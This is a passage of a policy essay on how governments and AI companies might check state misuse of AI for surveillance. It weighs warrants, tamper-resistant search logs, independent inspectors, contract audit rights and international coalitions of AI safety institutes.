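These limits matter less when the government investigates foreign spies. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners outside the United States, and the government already uses foreign intelligence powers to obtain their data from American companies. But an agency has to know which account's data to request, and a spy using an American front company looks like an American customer.

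Lu acknowledges that regulators have to choose between what is easy to measure and what best indicates danger. This trade-off is particularly bad for national-scale misuse, because the total a provider could most safely report is the least informative figure about an interior ministry with 24 chips. Lu suggests that future chips could prove that a customer is following the rules without revealing anything else. Like proofs from confidential computing, however, such a proof could not establish that surveillance was lawful.

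### When the government is the misuser

A repressive ministry could use reporting laws to find its critics, and it could use any power to demand companies' records in the same way. Kris takes this danger seriously. The same large companies serve armies, newspapers, universities and households, so a government that controls them gains power over private life as well as national security. Kris describes the US government taking stakes in important firms and using its investigative powers to hurt opponents and help allies. Kris is equally worried about companies limiting what a state may do, even though their executives "don't answer to the voters". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised both concerns.

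The usual reply is that police should need a warrant. Where courts are independent, this leaves the decision to a judge, who can see evidence that a company can't. But the requirement has to cover the data police would use. Under the 1979 ruling, the US Constitution doesn't require a warrant for the numbers a person dialled, which is the kind of data the imaginary ministry analysed, though US statutes add some protection. Somebody also has to enforce the requirement, because software can be built without a warrant check, as the Malian system was.

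An independent inspector with a security clearance could detect searches made without a judge's order more easily than an AI company could. The inspector could compare the searches officers ran with the orders judges signed, without revealing any secrets to the company. The company could support this by making a tamper-resistant log of searches a condition of sale, and it wouldn't need to read the log itself.

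Kris proposes related safeguards for government contracts, such as strong audit rights, record-keeping rules and better protection for contractors' employees who report abuse. Kris also suggests giving companies a legal right to sue if the government punishes or coerces them, and says that a government that won't accept a supplier's limits on military and intelligence work may need stronger limits in public law. This is a good answer to the complaint that companies shouldn't have a veto, but only if the public limits are enacted. A ban on suppliers' conditions can take effect with the next contract, whereas a new surveillance law may take years.

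None of this helps much in a country where the ministry also controls the judges and inspectors. There, a foreign company's refusal may be one of the few restraints left, even if the company is poorly informed.

Governments may also lack the staff to do what their powers allow. Zelikow and colleagues concede that agencies may not have the expertise or infrastructure to do all the evaluations themselves, and in late 2024 they couldn't tell whether the United States planned to invest enough. One remedy is an institution that works inside and outside the leading companies while protecting their trade secrets. Britain and the United States set up such bodies in 2023, and by the following year the two were jointly testing models from three leading companies. The nuclear classifier shows that an agency doesn't need to match a developer's engineers if it has knowledge they lack. Testing a model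 before release is still easier to staff than investigating its users, because the investigations have to continue for as long as the model is in use.

A government's legal powers also weaken at its borders. Albanese could telephone OpenAI's chief executive and open an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge the company, but most of the evidence and the people involved were abroad. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want a coalition of countries that assess threats and build defences together. Ten countries and the European Union took a first step in 2024 by agreeing to create a network of AI safety institutes, but China did not sign.

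A coalition like this should work fairly well against fraud rings and hostile intelligence services, since every member wants to stop them. A member that spies on its own citizens is a harder case, because its partners rely on it for intelligence and may prefer not to ask about the spying. The most useful government may then be that of a third country that hosts the data and is not a close ally of the misuser. Unit 8200's archive was stored in the Netherlands, which brought European law into a dispute between an American company and an Israeli customer. A ministry that needs only 24 chips can avoid this legal risk by keeping them in its own country.
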